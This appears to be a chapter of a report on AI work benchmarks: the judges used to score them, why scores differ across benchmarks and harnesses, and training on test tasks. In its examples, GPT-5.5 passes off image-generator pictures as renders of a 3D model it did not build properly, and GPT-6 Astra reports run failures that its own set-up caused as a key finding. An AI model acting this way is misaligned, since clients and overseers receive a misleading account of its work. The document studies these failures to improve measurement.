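In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported what happened when an automated judge was used to grade newer models' work. The center helps run the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects from section 2. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one produced by a paid professional, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's deliverable is at least as good as the professional's.

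The center built its judge from a leading AI agent. The judge was meant to open both deliverables in real applications, inspect them as a client would, and decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers tuned it on four earlier systems: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. They adjusted a single threshold until the judge's acceptance rate for the four together matched the human rate of 3.3 percent. Then, without changing the threshold, they used it on two models that it hadn't seen before:

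| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier systems (used for tuning) | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | About 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | About 2.3× |

The judge gave GPT-5.5 a higher automation rate than the 15.8 percent that human evaluators gave Claude Fable 5, the best model at the time. Anyone who mixed the two kinds of score would have wrongly ranked GPT-5.5 above Claude Fable 5. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates.

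The match on the earlier systems is weak evidence that the judge ever worked well. The researchers chose the threshold to produce that match, and a judge can also reach the right total by accepting some bad projects and rejecting the same number of good ones.

When few projects succeed, even a modest error rate can badly distort the result. Human evaluators rejected 93.75 percent of GPT-5.5's projects. The judge must have accepted at least 12 percent of those rejected projects, even if it also accepted every project the evaluators did. For the earlier systems, the figure was at most about 3 percent, so the judge's rate of wrong acceptances was at least roughly four times as high for GPT-5.5.

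One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this could happen. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements, and wanted a new floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. A render should be a picture of the 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but made it with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D project in the right software and inspect the geometry to catch the fake.

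The center argues that AI agents are still weak at operating professional software, so an AI judge has the same weakness as the AI workers it grades. The argument is convincing for 3D design. Office files are easier for an agent to open, but they can be similarly deceptive, like the spreadsheet totals without formulas in section 4.

The way the agents worked may also have contributed, although the center doesn't suggest this. In the new runs, a second AI agent criticised each deliverable, and the first kept revising it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The center found that this improved the work, but it might also have made the work particularly likely to be rated highly by another AI.

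The judge still got the ranking roughly right. Its order had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human order, where 1 means identical rankings, and it placed both new models well above the older ones. But it was worse at telling the new models apart. Human evaluators accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's projects than of GPT-5.5's, while the judge accepted only 5 percent more.

### When to use an automated judge

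The evidence supports using automated judges to rank models when the differences between the models are large. A company could also use an automated judge, ideally one from a different maker, to see whether a new version of its agent is better than the last. Automated judges are also reasonably good at narrow checks with a definite answer, such as whether a value matches its source, if they can see the relevant files or records.

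Automated graders are much cheaper than human ones. Gandalf cost about 40 cents per banking task in model fees with one of the cheaper models, while Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of an expert's review at $86.

To estimate what share of work a new model can do to a professional standard, people need to grade at least a random sample of its output. An automated score isn't good evidence of that share, especially when the model is newer than the ones used to tune the judge. The sample doesn't have to be very large. If the true automation rate is 6.25 percent, the rate from human grades on 100 random projects will usually be within about 5 points of it, close enough to show that an estimate of 17.9 percent is wrong. At $86 a review, that would cost $8,600.

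## How well do AI systems score, and why do the scores disagree?

The best AI systems of 2026 have scored from under 3 percent to over 75 percent on benchmarks of paid work. The table gives the best results on five benchmarks. People grade the work on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Date | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | September 2026 | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
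| GDPval | 44 occupations | February 2026 | 74% wins and ties (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Agents' Last Exam, all public tasks | 55 fields of computer work | June 2026 | 24.0% (GPT-5.5 in Codex) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | July 2026 | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| GDPx 1.0 | 11 specialised fields | November 2026 | 12% |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier | As above | June 2026 | 2.6% (several systems) |

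Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam with more than 250 industry experts and sorted its public tasks into three tiers. The hardest tier has 38 tasks, so a score of 2.6 percent means a system completed one. The average across systems was below 1 percent. The top score is much higher on Mercor's APEX-Accounting, which involves accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs and is closer to a bookkeeper's work than most of the benchmarks in the table. Claude Opus 5.5 led it in September with 61.8 percent.

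The GDPval result is the oldest in the table and probably understates what current models can do. In the original 2025 results from Patwardhan and colleagues, GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5 percent and GPT-5 had one of 39.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons. In the update they presented at ICLR in 2026, the top model won or tied roughly 74 percent.

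The increase from 12.5 to 74 percent may mix two measures, because the original paper defines its win rate as the share of deliverables rated better than the professional's, while the 74 percent includes ties. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of its comparisons and tied 14 percent, while GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting won 50 percent and tied 21 percent. The Pro version leads by 10 points on wins alone but by only 3 points when ties count. The research organisation Epoch AI shows wins alone by default on its GDPval chart, so a reader could see 60 percent there and 74 percent elsewhere for the same result.

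Counting ties with wins also raises the score at which a model equals a professional. A model that ties 14 percent of the time and wins as often as it loses would have a combined win and tie rate of 57 percent, above the 50 percent that people usually treat as parity. GPT-5.2 Pro is well past that point, with 60 wins for every 26 losses.

### The Remote Labor Index

AI systems score much lower on the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on projects that freelancers have already completed. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of their past work. Each sample had to include the brief, the input files and the finished deliverable. They collected 550 projects this way, added a few dozen that they found online or obtained from less common kinds of work, and kept 240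 after checking that each was complete. They had commissioned at least one of the added projects themselves, so not quite every project had an outside buyer.

Professionals took 28.9 hours on average to complete a project (the median was 11.5), and the median price was $200. In one project, the agent has to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover. In another, it has to replace the centre stone in a 3D model of an engagement ring and produce realistic pictures of the result in two colours of gold.

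Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics but found that a deliverable could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that the grading was reliable, because almost every deliverable failed, and two evaluators who each accepted 3 percent at random would agree about as often. The researchers' audits are more convincing. They rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, and two researchers regraded comparisons from 50 randomly chosen projects and found no wrongly rejected deliverables.

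Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists the results, which the table below also converts into numbers of projects:

| Model | Published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

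In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) reported a score of 16.1 percent for Fable 5 in early July. No whole number of projects out of 240 gives 16.1 percent, so this score presumably came from an incomplete set of projects.

Small differences on this leaderboard don't mean much. In October 2025, the gap between first and last place was four projects. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, Fable 5's true rate would probably be between 11 and 20 percent. Its 18-project lead over Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be luck, but Opus 4.8's five-project lead over GPT-5.5 could be.

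The index provides little evidence about clerks, mainly because the researchers excluded work that requires contact with the client or a team, and categories made up mostly of open-ended jobs. Together, these exclusions cover most clerical employment. Upwork has categories for data entry, virtual assistance and bookkeeping, but the largest ones in the index include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. The researchers also dropped content writing because AI could already do many of those projects.

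The agents did comparatively well on some of the work that most resembles office work. Even in 2025, report writing and data retrieval were among their few successes. The July result doesn't show that AI can do about a sixth of office work, because it is based on work such as animation and architecture.

### One model, very different scores

The results in the first table come from different models at different dates, which explains some of the disagreement. But the scores also differ widely for the same model:

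| Model | Higher score | Lower score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% on GDPval | 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% on APEX-Agents | 4.17% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% on APEX-Agents | About 0% on GDPx's finance and legal tasks |

The last row is the most surprising, because both tests cover finance and law. Kan and colleagues report that nearly every model scored zero on GDPx's finance and legal tasks. A banker or lawyer would get a very different impression of what a model can do depending on which benchmark they looked up.

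Much of that gap comes from designers choosing tasks that models fail. Kan and colleagues describe how hard it is to write finance tasks that leading models solve less than 20 percent of the time. When that is the aim, a top score of 12 percent mostly shows that the designers succeeded, not that AI can do 12 percent of the work in these fields.

The hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam has the same problem. Sun and colleagues reserve it for the hardest workflows, on which most agents score zero, while the easiest tier contains tasks that current agents can partly complete. Scores therefore differ between tiers largely because of how the designers sorted the tasks. The overall score of 24.0 percent is more informative, although it combines all three tiers in proportions the designers chose.

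Selecting for difficulty also makes a score depend on how old the benchmark is. The tasks in APEX-Agents were made harder with help from AI models. The best score was 30 percent in February 2026 and 75.5 percent by late September. Some of that increase might reflect changes to the test, since the current leaderboard links to version 1.1 of the tasks. But if a benchmark starts with tasks just beyond the best models, scores will usually be low at first and then rise quickly, even if the models were already good at the job's ordinary tasks.

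GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare an AI's deliverable with a professional's, and both can count a tie as a success. The index's pass mark is, if anything, more lenient. Its evaluators learn to allow the agent the same minor flaws and omissions as the freelancer, whereas a usable deliverable loses on GDPval if the expert prefers the professional's. The pass mark therefore can't explain why GPT-5 scored more than twenty times as high on GDPval. Most of the gap must come from differences in the work or the software the model used.

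In APEX-Agents, an AI judge checks the agent's answer against a list of facts rather than comparing it with a professional's deliverable. About 90 percent of tasks need only a text response. An answer with the right figure can pass despite clumsy wording, which might keep it from winning on GDPval.

**Partial credit.** Agents' Last Exam reports both the share of tasks that earned full marks and the average mark. These are the results for GPT-5.5 in Codex, the best system overall:

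| Tier | Tasks | Full marks | Average mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

Across the three tiers, the average mark is about 42 percent, while the overall pass rate is 24.0 percent. The choice of measure can also change the ranking. On the easiest tier, GPT-5.5 earned a higher average mark in the researchers' own harness than in Codex (67.4 against 64.7 percent) but fewer full passes (32.8 against 38.1 percent).

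Work can score zero even when a benchmark gives partial credit. The most common marking scheme in Agents' Last Exam starts with a condition that the work must meet, such as the file opening without errors. If the work fails that condition, it scores zero, however good the rest is. A spreadsheet with one broken formula could therefore score much higher than one that won't open, which seems right for most offices.

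GDPval consists mostly of text and office documents, while the Remote Labor Index contains many videos, 3D models and sound files. File type affected the results even within GDPval, where in 2025 GPT-5 did best on plain text and Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. Employers who need formatted workbooks could therefore have reason to choose a different model from employers who need replies to customers.

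For 3D models and videos, the software available to the agent is often part of the problem. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop doesn't run in the index's Linux set-up, so agents had to use a less capable alternative. Agents also tend to avoid programs with windows and menus. In Agents' Last Exam, 34 percent of the public tasks name such a program as the main tool, but most agents worked largely through typed commands and scripts.

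Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, so better control of software would not prevent all of them. They conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge of the field. If so, the obstacle may be smaller in office work. The scores fit this, since the leading models averaged roughly 50 to 55 percent on business and legal tasks but less than 25 percent on education tasks.

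The index uses work that freelancers had already delivered, whereas GDPval's experts wrote their tasks for the benchmark. Old projects may include awkward details that an expert writing a test would leave out. Brand and Burnham looked at the ten public projects in the index and suspected that many fiddly details account for the long hours. It's hard to say how much this lowers scores, because the index also covers different kinds of work from GDPval. A fair comparison would need animation tasks written by experts, or old projects made up of spreadsheets.

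Kan and colleagues say that safety systems lowered the overall GDPx scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra by stopping the models from answering some questions in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. A refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have done the work. Refusals should rarely matter for invoices and customer records, but they make an overall GDPx score a poor summary of ability in any one field.

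How two models compare can also depend on the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. On Agents' Last Exam, the two were roughly level. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0 percent in Codex and Fable 5 scored 22.0 percent in Claude Code, a difference of about three tasks. The results may differ because Fable 5's advantage lies mostly in visual work. In the index's July results, its floor plans and 3D models were visibly better than those of the other two AI systems.

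### Are longer tasks harder?

On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. This suggests that clerical tasks, which are often short, may be among the easiest to automate.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index's projects by how long they had taken freelancers, and found that AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress, is the length of human task that a model can complete reliably. This measure is based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The center found that the assumption doesn't hold for the index, and it continues to report the automation rate instead.

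The two findings are compatible if length predicts difficulty only among similar tasks. GDPval is mostly research and writing, where a longer task usually means more sources to read, more figures to check and more chances to make a mistake. In the index, the type of work changes along with the length. A skilled musician can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but current models can't do it well. Models can also finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours.

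The index's result is also based on less data than the total of 240 projects suggests. If the projects were split into four equal groups by length, each group would have 60, and a success rate near 16 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 points. A modest decline on longer projects could go unnoticed, although several models showed much the same flat pattern.

Neither result covers five-minute clerical tasks, which GDPval's review process discouraged. The type of work is probably a better guide than length to how well AI systems would do on these tasks. Looking up a supplier code and deciding whether two customers with similar names are the same person might both take a minute, but the second needs much more judgement.

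### How much depends on the set-up?

Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by 5 percentage points, without changing the model, by using the file-checking prompt mentioned in section 5. They instructed the model to convert each finished file into images, check every page for cut-off or overlapping text, and correct what it found. The share of responses in which the model inspected its work this way rose from 15 to 97 percent, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting faults fell from 86 to 64 percent.

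Five points is a useful gain for a page of instructions that anyone could reuse. Still, almost two thirds of the presentations had serious faults even after the model had checked them, so it must have missed many faults or been unable to fix them. The researchers also had GPT-5 produce four versions of a deliverable and pick the best. An employer could do the same for roughly four times the model fees.

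The changes to the Remote Labor Index were much larger. In 2025, agents in the researchers' own computer-use set-up had an hour per project by default, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate. In July 2026, each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The center also added the critic agent described in section 5, because agents tend to overrate their own output.

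The models and the set-up changed together, so it's unclear exactly how much each contributed to the increase from 2.5 to 15.8 percent. Two comparisons suggest that the models account for much of it. The index's team told Brand and Burnham that Claude Opus 4.5 already had longer time limits and more software, yet it scored only 3.75 percent. And in July, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with a critic, but Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, but mainly because it costs more for the same amount of text, and the center set both budgets so that few projects would run out of money.

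Higher spending doesn't reliably produce a better score. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 in Claude Code cost about $2,400 in model fees across the three tiers and scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 in Codex, which cost $570.

The best evidence for separating models from harnesses comes from experiments that combine many of each. For ShellBench, the set of personal errands from section 4, Koc and colleagues ran 19 models in up to five harnesses, making 84,600 attempts in all. They then measured the gap between the best and worst results in two ways:

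| Comparison | All 18 models tested in every harness | Five best models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical gap between models in the same harness | 47.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Typical gap between harnesses for the same model | 8.3 points | 9.6 points |

The model matters far more than the harness when choosing among all 18 models, but the two matter about equally among the best five. The gap between models had to shrink because Koc and colleagues picked those five for their high scores, but most employers would choose from a shortlist like this anyway.

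The choice of harness can also change which model ranks first. In Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 63.0 percent of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 55.4 percent. In Pi, another harness, Astra led by 65.3 to 61.0 percent. Astra scored 9.9 points lower in Claude Code than in Pi, so a leaderboard that used only Claude Code would have understated its ability.

Agents' Last Exam produced a similar result with professional tasks. Sun and colleagues estimate that the choice of model made, on average, about three times as much difference as the choice of harness, as long as the harness was well built. Some gaps between harnesses were still large. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20.4 percent of the tasks in Cursor, a programming tool, but only 13.2 percent in Claude Code, the harness made by the model's developer.

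Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts, can affect scores even more than the harness. On ShellBench, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 50.5 percent at its lowest setting and 66.4 percent at its highest, a bigger change than most harnesses made. But Gemini 4 Carbon scored about 4 points lower at its highest setting. A score reported without the harness and effort setting is therefore hard to reproduce, and an employer who uses the same model at a cheaper setting may get noticeably worse work.

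### Training for the test

AI developers can raise a model's score by training it on the test's own tasks or on very similar ones. Training on the test itself is easier when more of its tasks are public. All 480 tasks in the original APEX-Agents are public, as are 220 of GDPval's 1,320, 150 of the 1,490 in Agents' Last Exam, and 10 of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The human-judged GDPval scores come entirely from the public tasks, which developers have been able to practise on since September 2025. They may not have done so, and the tasks are too open-ended for a model to succeed just by memorising a short answer. But a newer model's score is weaker evidence of general ability than it would be on tasks nobody outside the project had seen.

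Public tasks can also get easier over time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5 percent of GDPval's public tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025, including what was likely to happen. An agent with web access can now look up what happened, which the professional couldn't.

The Remote Labor Index is better protected against leaked answers. Mazeika and colleagues say that they score agents on the 230 private projects, but the published rates are all fractions of 240, so the ten public ones seem to count as well. Even if Fable 5 had completed all ten because it had trained on them, it would still have completed 28 of the other 230, or 12.2 percent, which is nearly three times the best rate from February. Zapier's AutomationBench leaderboard also uses private tasks, and its top score rose almost sixfold in about seven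 months. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain gains this large.

Mercor has tried to measure the effect of public tasks more directly. It took existing public benchmarks, had experts write new tasks for them, and compared each model's score on the original with its score on the extended version. For BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the results were:

| Model | Original | Extended |
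| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.3% | 47.2% |

Models that looked almost equal on the original test were far apart on the extended version. This could be because developers had trained on the public questions, or because Mercor's experts had written harder ones. When every model scores close to 90 percent, there is little room for differences to show, and a harder test reveals them. People's scores on both sets of questions would help to show which explanation is right. If people found the new questions no harder, training on the old ones would be the likelier cause.

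Agents' Last Exam keeps some of its tasks private. Sun and colleagues checked that the public tasks were representative of the full set at release, and they plan to replace public tasks with private ones periodically. If a later model scored much higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, the likely explanation would be that it had been trained on the public tasks.

Keeping a benchmark's tasks private doesn't prevent developers from training on similar ones. Developers buy or build simulated workplaces, closely resembling the simulated offices in section 4, where a model attempts a task, is graded and learns from the result. Several companies, including Mercor, supply both benchmarks and training data. Parsewave, whose staff worked on ShellBench, has used the same method to make training tasks for leading AI developers. SemiAnalysis, which relied on specialist data companies for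 GDPx, credits start-ups that build such training environments with much of the recent improvement in benchmark scores.

These companies know how to write realistic tasks, which is a good reason to involve them. They also have a commercial reason to prefer difficult tasks and publicise low scores, since a test that exposes a weakness helps them sell data that might fix it. AI developers have the opposite incentive when they publish results for their own models. OpenAI designed GDPval and tests its own models on it, but a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, came first in the initial results. This is some evidence that OpenAI didn't design the test to favour its own models.

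Training a model on tasks similar to those in a benchmark can be legitimate. Sun and colleagues hope developers will try to raise scores on their benchmark, because they believe fields with a good automatic test tend to advance faster. If a model practises on thousands of simulated invoices and gets better at real ones, the employer benefits and the higher score is accurate for invoices. The score becomes misleading when people apply it to work the model hasn't practised. Benchmark designers have paid little attention to the smaller clerical occupations, so developers may well have fewer practice tasks for them too. A high score on banking or accounting tasks could therefore overstate how well the same model would do as a court clerk.

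## What does a workplace ask for that a self-contained task leaves out?

A self-contained task, meaning one whose instructions and files include everything needed to do it, is easy to give to an AI system and fairly easy to grade. Much office work doesn't arrive in that form. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and their account of GDPval's limits names five things that the benchmark leaves out. The examples in the table are invented:

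| Left out of GDPval | Example for an order clerk |
| --- | --- |
| Extensive tacit knowledge | One customer writes "boxes" when he means pallets |
| Personal data | Customers' real names, addresses and payment details |
| Company software | An order system with its own codes and quirks |
| Communication between people | Phoning the warehouse to ask whether a pallet has left |
| Working out what needs doing | Noticing on Monday that Friday's orders never reached the system |

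Tacit knowledge is what experienced workers know but have never written down. Some of it is spread across a team and its tools. Hua and colleagues cite a study of ship navigation by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, in which what each crew member knew and could do depended on their place in the team and the instruments in front of them. An order clerk who changes employer keeps her arithmetic and her eye for errors, but she can no longer draw on what a colleague knew about the pallets.

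Most of these exclusions have good reasons. A public benchmark can't include real customers' payment details, so GDPval's contributors replaced personal information with fictional data. As a result, an agent working with invented customers never has to decide whether a caller is entitled to hear someone's balance.

Hua and colleagues offer a rule for judging such omissions. If a requirement is in the benchmark's instructions or its designers' claims but the grading doesn't check it, the omission is an evaluation gap, and the designers should fix it or claim less. If the requirement comes only from the wider workflow, the omission is a scope boundary, and the score is still valid for what the designers claim it measures. For example, one GDPval task involves reviewing a grant, and the later sign-off and archiving are outside its scope. By this rule, most of the five exclusions are scope boundaries.

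### GDPval with shorter prompts

Patwardhan and colleagues tested one of the exclusions, the need to work out the context. They rewrote the prompts to leave out guidance such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The new prompts averaged 42 percent of the original length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read). Human experts graded GPT-5's work, and it did worse than with the full prompts. It had particular trouble working out the missing context.

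The experiment's result is plausible but supports only a modest conclusion. It used one model, from 2025, and an earlier version of the public tasks, so its win rates don't match GDPval's main results. The paper's discussion describes the performance as worse but doesn't give the size of the drop. The paper also doesn't report any test of professionals working from the short prompts, so we can't tell how much of the drop a person would have avoided.

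Some of the guidance missing from a shortened prompt is much easier to recover than the rest. Suppose the full prompt for a list of back orders says that the shipped quantities are on the second sheet, that partly shipped orders count as open, and that the list should be sorted by customer. An agent given the short prompt can find the second sheet by looking. It might infer the rule about partly shipped orders if an old list is among the files. But neither the agent nor a new clerk could know how to sort the list unless something in the files showed it. If the graders compared GPT-5's work with the original expert's, as in the main results, the expert also had the advantage of already knowing all of this.

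The test was lenient in another respect, because even the short prompts named a task and came with the files attached. GPT-5 didn't have to discover that somebody needed a list of back orders or find which shared folder held the orders.

Malay and colleagues ran roughly the reverse experiment on EnterpriseOps-Gym and found that a plan written by a human expert more than tripled one model's score on customer service tasks. Together, the two results suggest that a score depends heavily on how much of the thinking was already done by whoever wrote the instructions.

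### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

A test can use work that an organisation already does instead of tasks written for the test. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating this as AI improves. Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried it on his own job. The agents failed every task, although he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

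By October the idea had grown into the Epoch Automation Reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) introduced them with a set of recurring tasks from across the organisation. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models got roughly the context a new employee would get, a workspace and its own Google account. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

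The graders used rubrics based on what Epoch AI expects of its staff. A score of 100 percent would mean the organisation could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65 percent of the criteria on average.

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65 percent doesn't mean 65 percent of the way to automation, since the models may have earned their marks on the easier criteria. The models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. On every task, their work would have been sent back or revised if an employee had submitted it. Unlike GDPval's comparisons, this test measures whether an employer would accept the work, which is closer to what most people want to know.

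GPT-6 Astra made the most instructive error while running a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, though its own set-up had caused them. A clerk would make the same mistake if a fifth of the month's orders failed to import and she reported that sales had fallen. Her report would be wrong even if she did every step after the import correctly.

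Some office work requires taste. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch AI's graphic style to learn from, but it produced a chart so crowded with information that it was hard to read. A staff designer given the same task made a simple one. The instructions could have specified fewer labels, but samples are supplied so that nobody has to spell out such preferences.

The leading models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

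But missing information wasn't the main cause of either error. Astra could see that the runs had returned nothing, and Fable had the style samples. Both models might have made the same errors on a self-contained version of the task. The Automation Reports are therefore good evidence that AI doesn't yet meet one employer's standard, but weaker evidence that missing context is the reason.

Hong and colleagues also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because AI had become too good at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable one in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping the task lowers the average a little. If it had stayed in as a twelfth task of equal weight with a score of 100 percent, an average of 65 would have become about 68. More importantly, the researchers expect other tasks to pass from staff to software in the same way once the output no longer needs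 fixing.

A month later, Hong (2026) tested newer models and reached the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models tested on real Epoch AI tasks met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch AI's own capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

Eleven tasks from one research organisation can't represent office work, and none of the five areas is clerical. A keyer comparing sales orders with handwritten forms has clearer rules to follow than a researcher designing an experiment, so the leading models might come closer to an acceptable result on the keyer's work. An accounts department could test this by applying the same method to its own recurring jobs and judging the results by the standard its supervisor already uses.

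### The deadline Anna didn't ask about

Sometimes an agent has all the information it needs and answers the question correctly, but misses something the client would have wanted to know. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces DAYJOB: Tax, a benchmark of professional tax work, gives an example.

Anna is selling a condo that she moved out of in August 2024. She asks whether closing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Under the usual US rules, she can exclude up to $250,000 of her gain from tax if she lived in the condo for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent worked out that either date satisfies this rule. But if the sale were delayed past about the end of August 2027, she would have lived there for less than two of the previous five years and could lose the exclusion. At a 15 percent tax rate, losing the full $250,000 exclusion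 would cost her $37,500.

OpenAI's Astra never identified the deadline in five attempts. Anthropic's Opus identified it every time.

The standard is arguably strict, because a January closing would leave Anna seven months to spare, but property sales do fall through and a warning would take one sentence. An agent could calculate the deadline from the date she moved out, without access to a colleague or a company system. A self-contained task can therefore test whether an agent notices something nobody asked about, if the grading rewards it.

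Most benchmark instructions list what the agent should deliver, and an agent that has practised on such tasks may learn to stop when the list is complete. Clerical work has many equivalents to Anna's deadline. A keyer entering this week's invoices might notice that a regular supplier's bank details have changed, which can be a sign of fraud. In another DAYJOB case, a company that services silos assumes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews in five states. An agent that accepted the client's assumption would prepare the wrong tax filings from otherwise accurate records.

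The benchmark's 50 assignments include 1,789 files, typically 30 per assignment. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95 percent of the criteria. In October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2 percent. If each model attempted every assignment five times, those rates correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, so their order means very little.

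The low rates partly reflect the 95 percent threshold and the choice of difficult cases. Surge AI also sells training data and expert labour to AI developers, so it has the same interest in low scores as Mercor. The individual cases are more useful than the pass rates, because a reader can check the tax rule and decide whether a competent adviser would have mentioned the deadline.

Opus didn't reliably catch unasked questions either. When a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts, Opus 5.5 told them they weren't legally married, which Surge AI describes as an unverified assumption.

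### Why a short test works for people

A work-sample test for a human applicant leaves out most of the same things as GDPval. An applicant for an accounts job might spend half an hour matching invoices to purchase orders. The employer doesn't test whether she can remember a manager's instructions the next day, or whether she would ask someone before paying an odd-looking bill. If employers can infer a lot from such a limited test, it's natural to think that people can do the same with AI benchmarks.

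Even for people, work-sample scores predict job performance less well than their reputation suggests. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put the correlation between the two at 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This was the highest correlation of any predictor on their list. Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005) suspected that flawed older data had inflated the estimate. In *A Meta-Analysis of Work Sample Test Validity*, they found an average correlation of 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings and other measures of performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept the figure of 0.33 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*.

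A correlation of 0.33 means that scores account for about 11 percent of the variation in performance. If an employer picks two applicants at random and scores follow the usual bell curve, the one with the higher score will be the better worker about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. With a correlation of 0.54, it would be 68 percent.

A short test of job applicants works partly because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904. A high score on invoice matching is therefore some evidence that an applicant will also learn the order system quickly.

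General ability can only be part of the explanation, though. Roth and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 between work samples and tests of cognitive ability, and Sackett and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.31 between cognitive ability and job performance. If work samples predicted performance only because they measured general ability, their correlation with performance would be about 0.32 × 0.31, or 0.10. The calculation is rough because the researchers corrected the two figures differently, but it leaves most of the 0.33 unexplained. The rest presumably comes from skills that the test and the job share, and from traits such as care and persistence.

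An accounts job also requires abilities that are easy to overlook because nearly every applicant has them, such as holding a conversation, remembering last week and recognising an empty file as a problem. An employer can leave these out of the test without losing much, since they don't help to tell applicants apart. The validity figures describe how well a test ranks people who already have these abilities.

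### Why the inference is weaker for AI

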